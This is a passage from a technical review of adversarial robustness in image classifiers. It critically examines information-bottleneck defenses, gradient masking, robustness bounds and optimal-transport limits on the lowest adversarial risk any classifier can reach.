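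The robustness measure also fails to track the robot's task success. Its average was 1.24 nats at the smallest budget and 1.30 at the largest, although earlier work that Tai cites found that PGD at 16/255 cuts OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from over 95% to under 5%. Mutual information between clean and attacked actions stays high whenever one predicts the other, even if the attacked action is reliably wrong. On one task set, adversarial fine-tuning lowered the measure from at least 1.26 nats to at most 0.21. Either the fine-tuning damaged the model or the measure penalizes the defense, and it is hard to tell which without success rates for the fine-tuned model.

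## What information measures show about FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks

An accuracy limit applies to robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under the best possible attack. FGSM may be much weaker than that attack, so a classifier's accuracy under FGSM can exceed the limit without contradicting it. If the 77.0% that Zhu and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10 were a true limit, and a network covered by it scored 85% under FGSM, that would show only that FGSM had missed adversarial examples for at least 8% of the images.

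The Carlini-Wagner attack produces distances instead of an accuracy. Each adversarial example it finds shows that the nearest error is at most that far away, while a certificate shows that the nearest error is at least a certain distance away. For a correctly classified input,

certified radius ≤ distance to the nearest error ≤ distance found by the attack.

If a new training method increases the distance the attack finds, the distance alone doesn't show whether the network has become more robust or the attack has searched less well.

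Theorems about FGSM's success rate also give only lower bounds on adversarial risk, because the risk depends on every x′ within the budget and FGSM computes just one of them from the gradient. A proof that FGSM succeeds on at least 30% of inputs shows that adversarial risk is at least 30%, but a proof that it succeeds on at most 3% gives no upper bound on the risk.

### The information bottleneck

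An information bottleneck is a representation Z of the input X that keeps what predicts the label Y and discards as much else as possible. Training aims to

minimize −I(Z; Y) + β · I(Z; X),

where β sets the price of each nat that Z keeps about the input. The argument that this should make a network robust has four premises:

1. An input holds some information that predicts its label and much more that does not.
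2. A network trained only for accuracy keeps some of the irrelevant information.
3. Attackers change the prediction by way of that irrelevant information.
4. A penalty on I(Z; X) removes the irrelevant information first, because removing the rest would cost accuracy.

If all four claims hold, compression leaves the attacker less information to use. The weakest is the claim that attackers rely on irrelevant information. In the two-Gaussian example, every coordinate helps to predict the label, and FGSM succeeds by shifting all of them at once. The sign of the coordinates' sum is a severe compression that keeps only 0.693 nats about the input, 0.585 of them about the label, yet its adversarial risk at budget 0.1 is still 15.9%.

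Compression can even favor the more fragile of two representations. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, test bottleneck training on a problem with two kinds of feature. One feature equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other 100 features are normal with mean 0.3y and variance 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 cannot change the sign of the first feature, but it can move each of the others all the way to the opposite class's distribution. Two ways of compressing the input to a single bit then compare as follows:

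| Representation | Information about the input (nats) | Information about the label (nats) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 0.693 | 0.495 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Sign of the sum of the other 100 | 0.693 | 0.683 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The penalty is the same for both representations at every β, and the fragile one predicts the label better, so it scores better on the bottleneck objective. Mutual information does not depend on how far an input must move before Z changes, but robustness within a perturbation budget does. Korshunova and colleagues had thought compression might push the network toward the less fragile feature. Their trained bottleneck model appeared more robust than a linear classifier, but only when they averaged its predictions over random draws of Z.

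On another of their problems, the ideal bottleneck would be robust. One feature always has the same sign as the label and ranges up to 10 in size, while a second feature has the right sign only 90% of the time and never exceeds 1 in size. The sign of the first feature is the best compression, and it is harder to attack than the second feature. But the trained bottleneck classifier also used the second feature, and shifting that feature by 1 was enough to fool it. Training may therefore miss an objective's optimum even when that optimum would be robust.

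### The variational objective and its early results

For a deterministic network with continuous inputs, I(Z; X) is typically infinite, so it cannot serve as a penalty. Alemi and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made it finite by adding noise. Their encoder computes a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of Z and then draws Z from that normal distribution. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) minimizes the average of

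−ln q(y|z) + β · ln[ p(z|x) / q(z) ].

Here p(z|x) is the encoder's distribution, q(y|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the true label, and q(z) is a fixed standard normal distribution. The average of the second logarithm equals I(Z; X) plus the KL divergence from the true distribution of Z to q(z). KL divergence is never negative, so this average is an upper bound on I(Z; X). By a similar argument, the average of the first term is at least H(Y) − I(Z; Y). Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the bottleneck objective, up to the constant H(Y).

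The VIB bound can be loose. Suppose the encoder gives one coordinate a mean of +3 for one class and −3 for the other, with variance 1. The penalty is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats, although Z can hold at most 0.693 nats about the input. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB; Fischer, 2020) replaces q(z) with a normal distribution centered on a learned mean for each class. CEB penalizes only what Z holds about the input beyond its label, so the penalty in this example is zero if the learned means are +3 and −3. The penalty has weight e^(−ρ), so a larger ρ means less compression.

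VIB and CEB both looked like promising defenses. Alemi and colleagues reported that VIB networks withstood FGSM better than ordinary networks on MNIST, with the best results near β = 0.1, and that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed larger changes to fool them. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) reported that CEB networks outperformed adversarially trained ones under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 PGD attacks, without losing clean accuracy.

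### Gradient masking and the 2021 re-evaluation

Gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Large scores alone can cause it. In the two-Gaussian example with loss ln(1 + e^(−y·s)), multiplying the score s by 100 changes no predictions, so the robust accuracy at budget 0.1 remains 84.1%. But for a correctly classified input, the gradient is now proportional to roughly e^(−100·y·s), where s is the original score. Once y·s exceeds about 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The measured accuracy under FGSM rises to about 97%.

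The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem because it minimizes the gap between raw scores, and the slope of that gap stays constant however large the scores become. Other forms of masking can still defeat the attack, since it also follows gradients.

Korshunova and colleagues looked for masking in VIB and CEB networks. On MNIST they followed the original VIB design, with a 256-dimensional Z and 12 random draws of Z per prediction, and trained ten networks for each value of β. Clean accuracy was between 98.2% and 98.9%. Under FGSM, the VIB networks again did far better than a deterministic baseline, but the best β was now 0.01.

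The VIB networks scored above 10% on MNIST under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same solid gray, after which no classifier can do better than guessing, which is right about 10% of the time. FGSM must therefore have missed adversarial examples within the budget.

A stronger attack then found such examples at smaller budgets. The researchers ran 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.2 and restarted it from many random points. As the number of restarts grew, the accuracy of the VIB networks with β = 0.01 fell to zero. On a smooth loss surface, a few starting points usually suffice, so a large benefit from restarts suggests that the gradients often fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples. At a budget of 0.1, the VIB networks looked less robust than the undefended baseline after enough restarts.

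The CIFAR-10 tests used networks with a ResNet-18 encoder and over 90% clean accuracy, and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Under 20-step PGD from a single start, some undefended deterministic networks beat the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their adversarially trained network. Undefended networks should not be this robust, so the attack must have been failing.

The researchers therefore combined three stronger attacks. Two were versions of AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, each with 100 steps and five restarts. The third was MultiTargeted, which aims at specific wrong classes, with 200 steps and ten restarts. The deterministic networks' accuracy fell to zero. The CEB networks' accuracy varied widely with the random seed, and the best network reached 15.8%. Plots of that network's loss around test images showed large flat regions, which helps explain why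 attacks on the usual cross-entropy loss had stalled.

The paper concludes that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defense and that masking had probably inflated the earlier results. It leaves open whether bottlenecks help at all. Some CEB networks were clearly better than the baseline under the strongest attack, but the 15.8% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the cause of the variation between seeds is unknown.

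### Later bottleneck defenses

Zhai and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, published a few months before the re-evaluation, had already found VIB unimpressive. Their own method, AIB, estimates I(Z; X) with a critic network, as Zhu and colleagues did, and trains the encoder to lower the estimate. They tested it with FGSM, a targeted version of FGSM, and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps toward its nearest decision boundary, so its distances, like those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, are upper estimates. On MNIST the results were:

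| Training method | Accuracy under FGSM, budget 0.1 | DeepFool ℓ2 measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 1.13 |
| Dropout | 36.1% | 1.86 |
| VIB | 16.4% | 1.36 |
| AIB | 72.1% | 2.20 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, compressed less well than VIB at a given level of label information but did better against both attacks. Compression therefore cannot explain the whole ranking. AIB's lead is also hard to interpret, because an encoder can reduce the critic's estimate by storing information where the critic does not detect it. Zhai and Zhang did not use PGD with restarts, the test that brought VIB down to zero.

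Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, responded directly to the concern about masking. Their method, CausalIB, adds noise to the features of a VIB network and penalizes differences in how the output responds to different draws of that noise. They argue that it does not mask gradients because FGSM is weaker than PGD, attacks without access to the network are weaker than attacks with access, and very large budgets reduce accuracy to chance or below. They also ran AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for the ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy was:

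| Method | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 88.1% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| VIB | 91.9% | 41.9% | 22.8% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
| CausalIB | 91.8% | 54.1% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 28.7% |

The AutoAttack column is the best evidence that bottlenecks provide some robustness, since AutoAttack combines several attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The simpler attacks overstated that robustness. CausalIB's accuracy under FGSM was almost twice its accuracy under AutoAttack, and its accuracy under Carlini-Wagner was nearly seven points higher than under AutoAttack. In the same paper, a network trained on PGD examples kept 61.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 35.9% for CausalIB.

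The comparison with attacks that lack access to the gradients is less reassuring than Hua and colleagues suggest. PGD reduced CausalIB's accuracy to 35.9% with access and 36.0% without it, so access barely helped the attacker. Against VIB, FGSM was slightly stronger without access, leaving 39.4% accuracy compared with 41.9%. That reversal is one of the signs of gradient masking that the checks were meant to detect. Even a network that passes every such check can have adversarial examples that none of the attacks found.

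Another approach keeps adversarial training and uses information measures to decide which examples to weight more heavily. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *InfoAT* that CIFAR-10 images with high mutual information between input and representation are easier to attack. They cannot compute that quantity for a single image, so they substitute the entropy of the network's predicted class probabilities. Their justification assumes that the network is deterministic, so the prediction has zero entropy once the image is known. But they compute the entropy of the predicted probabilities for one known image, which is the quantity they had set to zero.

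They measure the network's uncertainty about an image. An uncertain prediction often lies near a decision boundary, so it would be easier to change regardless of what the representation had stored. Their training objective also rewards high mutual information between attacked inputs and their representations. In this respect it resembles the training method of Zhu and colleagues more than an information bottleneck, which would penalize that information.

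### Compressible weights

Compression can also refer to a network's weights. A layer is compressible in this sense if a few of its neurons, or a few of the directions along which it stretches its input, account for most of its total weight. Engineers want this property because it lets them delete the rest with little effect on the network. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, find that this kind of compressibility makes networks easier to attack.

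A single layer shows why. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures its overall size. A layer with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and doesn't stretch any perturbation. A layer with one singular value of 10 and the rest zero has the same norm. This compression leaves the attacker only one direction to use, but the layer makes a perturbation in that direction ten times longer.

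Barsbey and colleagues combine such stretching factors across layers into an upper bound on the average loss under attack. Among small networks with different degrees of compressibility, the bound correlated closely with the measured effect of attacks (0.947). An upper bound that rises with compressibility does not prove that the risk rises too, so the evidence for a higher risk comes mainly from the experiments. The researchers made networks more compressible in several ways, including penalties during training and low-rank layers. Accuracy under attack fell in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The effect persisted under adversarial training and when they reused a network's features for a different dataset.

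This finding undermines the broad intuition that a simpler network gives an attacker less to exploit. It does not directly test the information bottleneck, because compressible weights do not necessarily reduce I(Z; X). In the two-Gaussian example, the sum of the coordinates uses only one direction of the input, yet its mutual information with the input is infinite.

Compressibility also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many inputs. Simply enlarging all the weights made ordinary attacks stronger but did not make networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations.

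### Information between the perturbation and the output

Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, train networks that recognize objects in three-dimensional scans. They add a penalty on I(ρ; y′), the mutual information between the perturbation ρ and the network's output y′ on the perturbed input. They argue that a low value limits the harm an attack can do:

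average increase in error ≤ √( I(ρ; y′) / 2 ).

The first steps of the derivation are sound. Here δ is the total variation distance between the distribution of outputs y′ for one perturbation ρ and the output distribution averaged over all perturbations. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two distributions. The average of that KL divergence over ρ is exactly I(ρ; y′), so the average of δ is at most √(I(ρ; y′)/2).

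The next step wrongly treats δ as an upper bound on the increase in error. Measuring that increase requires comparing attacked outputs with clean ones, but δ compares attacked outputs with each other. The definition of δ also leaves out the true label, which is needed to tell whether an output is an error.

A universal perturbation uses the same ρ for every input, so ρ has no entropy, I(ρ; y′) = 0, and the claimed bound implies that error cannot increase. But in the two-Gaussian example, adding 0.2 to every coordinate of every input raises the overall error from 2.3% to 25%. The inputs labeled +1 move farther from the boundary, and almost all are still classified correctly. The sums of the inputs labeled −1 become centered on zero, so the classifier gets half of them wrong.

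The claim also fails for attacks that depend on the input. FGSM shifts every coordinate in this example by −εy, so the perturbation and the label determine each other, and I(ρ; y′) equals the mutual information between label and prediction. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers this value from 0.256 nats to zero, while the error rises from 15.9% to 50%. A perfectly robust classifier would always output the true label, so its I(ρ; y′) would be ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the highest possible value, and it would receive the largest penalty.

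The increase in error is at most the total variation distance between the joint distributions of (label, clean output) and (label, attacked output). A low I(ρ; y′) does not guarantee that this distance is small.

The training method may still work for other reasons. Darabi and colleagues tested PointPillars, a network that detects objects in laser scans, against an iterated form of FGSM. The network's average precision on pedestrians was 30.6% with no defense, 37.6% with adversarial training, 43.4% with the information penalty added, and 51.4% when the harder training objectives were also introduced gradually. They found that without the gradual schedule, the penalty conflicted with the prediction loss and the network could forget what it had learned. They attribute the conflict to the network's sensitivity to its input, but the FGSM example suggests another source. If the perturbation depends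 on the label, accurate predictions necessarily share information with the perturbation.

### A classifier with hidden random weights

Yu and Gao (2021), in *Robust and Information-theoretically Safe Bias Classifier against Adversarial Attacks*, prove an upper bound on the success of FGSM itself. They start from a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space, so near any input x it has the form

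F(x) = Wₓx + Bₓ.

The bias classifier uses only Bₓ, the constant part of F(x), and predicts the class with the largest entry, whereas an ordinary classifier uses all of F(x). Ordinary training leaves little useful information in Bₓ, and on MNIST the bias part of one small network was only 15.6% accurate. Adversarial training on both Bₓ and F(x) raised its accuracy to 99.1%. Because Bₓ is constant within each region, its gradient is zero and FGSM cannot attack it directly. An attacker can instead use the gradient of F and hope the resulting perturbation also changes Bₓ.

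To block this, Yu and Gao draw a random matrix R, with entries uniformly distributed between −λ and λ, and release F(x) + Rx instead of F(x). The attacker sees the values and gradients of the sum but does not know F or R separately. The added term is linear, so it leaves Bₓ and every prediction unchanged, while the gradient becomes Wₓ + R. If λ is large, R dominates Wₓ and FGSM moves each pixel in a nearly random direction. The paper calls a classifier "information-theoretically safe" against an attack if the attack's direction is completely random, a term borrowed from cryptography.

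For two classes, the theorem states that

FGSM success rate ≤ e^(nμ/λ) · C.

Here n is the number of input coordinates, every entry of Wₓ is smaller than μ/2 in absolute value, and C is the rate at which completely random signs change the prediction. The proof first bounds the probability of each sign for a single pixel. FGSM moves the pixel in the direction given by the sign of U + V, where U comes from Wₓ and is smaller than μ in absolute value, and V is the difference between two random weights. Each sign therefore has probability at most ½(1 + μ/λ). Over n pixels, any pattern of signs has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ(1 + μ/λ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(nμ/λ) times its probability under completely random signs. The success rate is therefore at most e^(nμ/λ) times C.

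The factor grows quickly with the number of pixels, which is in the exponent. The experiments used λ = 100. The table below takes C from the paper's measurements at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, which were 0.97% for MNIST and 1.71% for CIFAR-10. The measured networks had ten classes, so the values only illustrate the scale of the two-class bound.

| Input | μ | Factor e^(nμ/λ) | Bound on FGSM success |
|---|---|---|---|
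| MNIST, n = 784 | 0.1 | 2.19 | 2.1% |
| MNIST, n = 784 | 1 | 2,540 | vacuous |
| CIFAR-10, n = 3,072 | 0.1 | 21.6 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, n = 3,072 | 1 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | vacuous |

With n = 784 and μ = 1, reducing the factor to 1.1 would require λ ≈ 8,200. A separate theorem covers m classes, but its bound includes the term (m − 2)²/√λ. For ten classes and λ = 100, this term alone is 6.4, so the bound is vacuous for every network in the experiments. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require λ ≈ 41 million.

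The measured results were much better than these bounds. The table gives the share of images on which a multi-step gradient attack produced an error, first with the gradient of F and then with R added:

| ℓ∞ budget | MNIST, F alone | MNIST, R added | CIFAR-10, F alone | CIFAR-10, R added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 1% | 41% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 2% | 58% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 2% | 77% | 22% |

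The CIFAR-10 rates include the roughly 17% of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Since R changes no prediction, both columns for each dataset describe the same classifier with the same adversarial risk. On CIFAR-10 at budget 0.3, that risk is at least 77%, even though the error rate looks lower once R hides the gradient. Yu and Gao argue that their network does not hide its gradient because the bias part has no gradient. But the network still fits the definition of gradient masking, because it has adversarial examples that its gradients do not reveal.

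An attacker who learns R can subtract Rx and then attack F alone. Even without R, an attacker can train a substitute network on the classifier's outputs and attack the substitute. When Yu and Gao tried this on MNIST at budget 0.3, the substitute attack caused errors on 13% of images, compared with 2% for the gradient attack that R was meant to defeat.

The random matrix R also has a weakness that the theorem does not cover, because the attack that exploits it is not FGSM. A one-time pad, the standard example of perfect secrecy in cryptography, is secure only if its key is used once, but the same R masks the gradient at every input. An attacker can average the gradients over many inputs and subtract that average from the gradient at x. R cancels exactly, leaving Wₓ minus its own average, which shows how the network's response at x differs from its typical response.

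## Class overlap and the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach

The data can limit the robustness of every classifier, whereas an attack on a trained network limits only the robustness of that network. If an attacker can turn a cat photograph and a dog photograph into the same third image, a classifier must give that image a single label, so it fails under attack on at least one of the two photographs. The more such pairs there are, the higher the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach.

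Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) use this observation in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* to derive the exact lowest adversarial risk for two classes. For a finite set of images, the calculation requires only the distances between images of different classes.

### From conflicting pairs to a transport cost

Two inputs from different classes conflict if some point lies within the budget ε of both. For any norm, this happens exactly when they are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can then move both to their midpoint. Conflicting pairs get a cost of zero:

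c(x, x′) = 0 if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε, and 1 otherwise.

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. A rearrangement, or coupling, pairs the inputs of class +1 with the inputs of class −1 so that each class keeps its own distribution. Let C(ε) be the lowest average cost of any coupling, which is the smallest possible share of pairs that do not conflict. For two equally likely classes, the theorem states that

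C(ε) = 1 − 2R*(ε),

where R*(ε) is the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier. The accuracy limit is therefore (1 + C(ε))/2.

One half of the proof is short. For a classifier f, let a(x) be 1 if f labels x correctly everywhere within the budget, and 0 otherwise. If x and x′ conflict, a(x) + a(x′) is at most 1, and otherwise it is at most 2. In both cases

a(x) + a(x′) ≤ 1 + c(x, x′).

The left side, averaged over a coupling, is twice the robust accuracy of f. The adversarial risk of f is therefore at least (1 − average cost)/2. Every coupling gives a valid bound, and the one with the lowest average cost gives the strongest.

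The other half of the proof shows that some classifier reaches this bound. The dual of the optimal coupling problem assigns a number to every input. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some optimal assignment uses only zeros and ones, and they construct the best classifier from it. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof of the same formula.

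Without an attacker, only identical inputs conflict, so C(0) is the total variation distance between the classes and R*(0) is the Bayes error. With an attacker, C(ε) is the smallest total variation distance the attacker can leave between the classes. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) extend the result to classes of unequal frequency and show that R*(ε) is the Bayes error for the hardest pair of attacked distributions, each within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of its original. The attacker can therefore choose a strategy without knowing the classifier and still force an error rate of R*(ε).

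### Eight points on a line

Suppose ε = 1 and there are eight equally likely inputs. Class +1 has inputs at 0, 3, 10 and 20, and class −1 has inputs at 1.5, 4.5, 15 and 25. Inputs from different classes conflict if they are at most 2ε = 2 apart, so 0 conflicts with 1.5, 1.5 with 3, and 3 with 4.5.

For equally weighted points, the minimum-cost coupling is a matching, in which each input has exactly one partner. Here it matches 0 with 1.5 and 3 with 4.5. Two of the four pairs then have zero cost, so C = 0.5 and R* = (1 − 0.5)/2 = 25%. Each of these two conflicting pairs forces at least one error among the eight inputs. Matching 1.5 with 3 instead would leave 0 and 4.5 without conflicting partners, so only one pair would have zero cost. The average cost would then be 0.75, and the bound on the risk would be only 12.5%.

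One classifier that reaches an adversarial risk of 25% labels everything below 1.25 as +1 and switches labels at 1.25, 2.25, 3.25, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 22.5. Under attack, it fails only on 1.5 and 3. It labels all eight inputs correctly without an attack, so the attack causes all of the risk.

Every conflict involves the input at 1.5 or the input at 3, so these two are a natural choice to give up. For two classes, the König-Egerváry theorem guarantees that the smallest number of inputs whose removal leaves no conflicts equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no inputs. For images, a computer marks every pair from different classes within 2ε of each other and runs a standard matching algorithm to find this number.

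### The limit for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and independent coordinates of variance 1. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the transport problem for this case:

R*(ε) = Φ(−α), where α = min ‖μ − z‖₂ over all shifts z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker subtracts z from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1, which brings the means closer together. The remaining distance between them is 2α. The budget limits the size of z in the attacker's norm, but α is always an ℓ2 length because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

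In the two-Gaussian example, every coordinate of μ is 0.2. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best z is 0.1 in every coordinate. The difference μ − z is then 0.1 in each of 100 coordinates, so it has length 1 and R* = Φ(−1) = 15.9%. The classifier that returns the sign of the sum has exactly this adversarial risk.

After the shift in this example, the inputs are normal with means of 0.1 or −0.1 in every coordinate. The Bayes error for these two distributions is Φ(−1), or about 15.9%, so even a classifier designed for this one attack gets at least that share of the shifted inputs wrong. Since the shift is within the budget, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least Φ(−1).

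With an ℓ2 budget of r, the best shift shortens μ from length 2 to 2 − r, so R* = Φ(r − 2). The sum classifier again has exactly this risk, so it is optimal at every ℓ2 budget up to 2.

When some coordinates are stronger than others, the best classifier can change with the budget. For an ℓ∞ attacker and positive means, the best shift is zᵢ = min(μᵢ, ε), so the attacker completely erases every feature whose mean is at most ε. Suppose that 4 coordinates have mean 1, another 400 have mean 0.1, and the budget is 0.1:

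| Classifier | Clean error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker, uses all 404 coordinates | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Best at budget 0.1, uses the 4 strong coordinates | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Using the 400 weak coordinates cuts the clean error by a factor of ten but almost triples the adversarial risk. No classifier achieves both the lowest clean error and the lowest adversarial risk on this distribution.

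The formula assumes the class means are known. Schmidt and colleagues studied learners who must estimate them, and their upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed differ by a factor of about log d. Bhagoji and colleagues replace this range with a single expression for the lowest expected risk after n examples. Their derivation gives the next input a variance of 1 around the estimated mean, but the variance should be 1 + 1/(m + n) because the learner is still uncertain about the mean. Here 1/m is the prior variance of each coordinate of the mean. The correction is small in Schmidt and colleagues' setting, where m grows with √d.

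### Threes and sevens

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural images, so Bhagoji and colleagues applied the theorem directly to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing). For each dataset, they computed all four million distances between images in the two classes and found the best matching at each ℓ2 budget. They then compared the resulting limit with the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under PGD attack on the same data.

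The networks had a clean accuracy of 99.9% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10. Under attack, they fell short of the limit, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging at ℓ2 budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Since PGD can miss adversarial examples, the true gaps may be larger than measured.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training failed because, at these budgets, much of the perturbed data lies near the decision boundary. Class overlap cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-10. A later paper, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021), used 5,000 images per class and found that the limit rises above zero only at budgets over about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 1.5, some classifier could therefore classify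 all of these CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, but training did not produce one.

The ℓ∞ results were even less informative. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy limit was almost always 100% until the budget reached 0.5. Two different digits almost always have some pixel that is nearly black in one and nearly white in the other, so their ℓ∞ distance is large even if most of their pixels agree. At a budget of 0.5 the limit dropped to 50%, because the attacker can turn every image solid gray. For CIFAR-10, the limit stayed at 100% up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the common budget of 8/255.

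### How far apart image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured ℓ∞ distances across all the classes of four datasets. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection. Training images of different classes start to conflict when the budget reaches half the smallest distance between them:

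| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Budget at first conflict, training images | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

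The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates. One SVHN image appears with conflicting labels, so any classifier must make an error even with no perturbation. Among 73,257 training images, that error lowers the accuracy limit by only about 0.001 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues prove that if inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, there is a classifier that no perturbation of size at most ε can fool. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves x by at most ε, the attacked input is still within ε of x, which belongs to the correct class. By the triangle inequality, it is more than ε from every other class, so the classifier still returns the right label.

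At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, training images from different classes therefore do not overlap, so a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy on them. If the 77.0% that Zhu and colleagues estimated were a true limit, it would come from the representation they studied and not from overlap among these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on such datasets, and that the trade-off seen in practice comes from current training methods. The Gaussian example with 404 coordinates shows that the trade-off can be unavoidable for other distributions, so this conclusion depends on whether the classes are also separated among images outside the dataset.

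### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, conflicts between pairs may not determine the lowest risk. For example, suppose the ℓ2 budget is 1 and three equally likely inputs of different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If each side is 1.9 long, every pair of inputs conflicts, but no point is within the budget of all three. A classifier can choose at random between the two possible classes at each contested point, so it is right half the time on every input and the lowest risk is 50%. If each side is 1.7 long, the attacker can move all three inputs to the center, which raises the lowest risk to 66.7%.

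Randomness lowers the minimum risk in the larger triangle. A classifier that always gives the same label to the same point can be robust on only one of the three inputs, so its risk is at least 66.7%. Randomness never lowers the minimum risk when there are only two classes.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, cover all these cases with a conflict hypergraph. Each hyperedge is a set of inputs, all from different classes, that the attacker can move to a common point. Let pᵥ be the probability of input v in the data, and let qᵥ be the probability that the classifier labels v correctly after the worst permitted change. The accuracy limit is the solution of a linear program:

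maximize Σ pᵥqᵥ, subject to qᵥ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵥ ≤ 1 over the inputs in each hyperedge.

A single input also counts as a hyperedge, so each qᵥ is at most 1. For the larger triangle, the best solution is qᵥ = ½ for all three inputs, while for the smaller one the three values can sum to at most 1.

The number of possible hyperedges grows so quickly that the full program is impractical for ten classes. Dai and colleagues therefore keep only conflicts among at most two, three or four inputs. Dropping constraints cannot lower the maximum, so the result is a valid upper limit on accuracy, though possibly a loose one. If only pairs remain, setting every qᵥ to ½ satisfies the constraints, so the limit can never fall below 50%. This holds even when the attacker can move every input to the same point, where the true limit for ten equally likely classes is 10%.

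At moderate budgets, the omitted conflicts made almost no difference. In the ten-class CIFAR-10 training set at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the researchers found about 3 million conflicts among three inputs and 10 million among four, but adding them did not change the limit. A three-way conflict matters only if the values the solution gives its three inputs would otherwise sum to more than 1, as in the larger triangle. In separate tests with three classes, three-way conflicts had no effect until the lowest risk exceeded 40%.

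Dai and colleagues also bounded the lowest risk from above, using a theorem that guarantees a large set of inputs with no conflicts among them. The upper and lower bounds were nearly equal at small budgets, so the lowest risk on these training images is known almost exactly. On CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships, with 1,000 images per class, networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an error of about 60% at a budget where the lowest possible risk was close to zero, and using larger networks reduced the error only slightly.

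The gap for certified accuracy was also large. Dai and colleagues took the best certified models from a leaderboard in 2023 and compared them with the limits for ten classes:

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Best certified accuracy | Accuracy limit from training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 73% | 100% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 56% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 20% | 100% |

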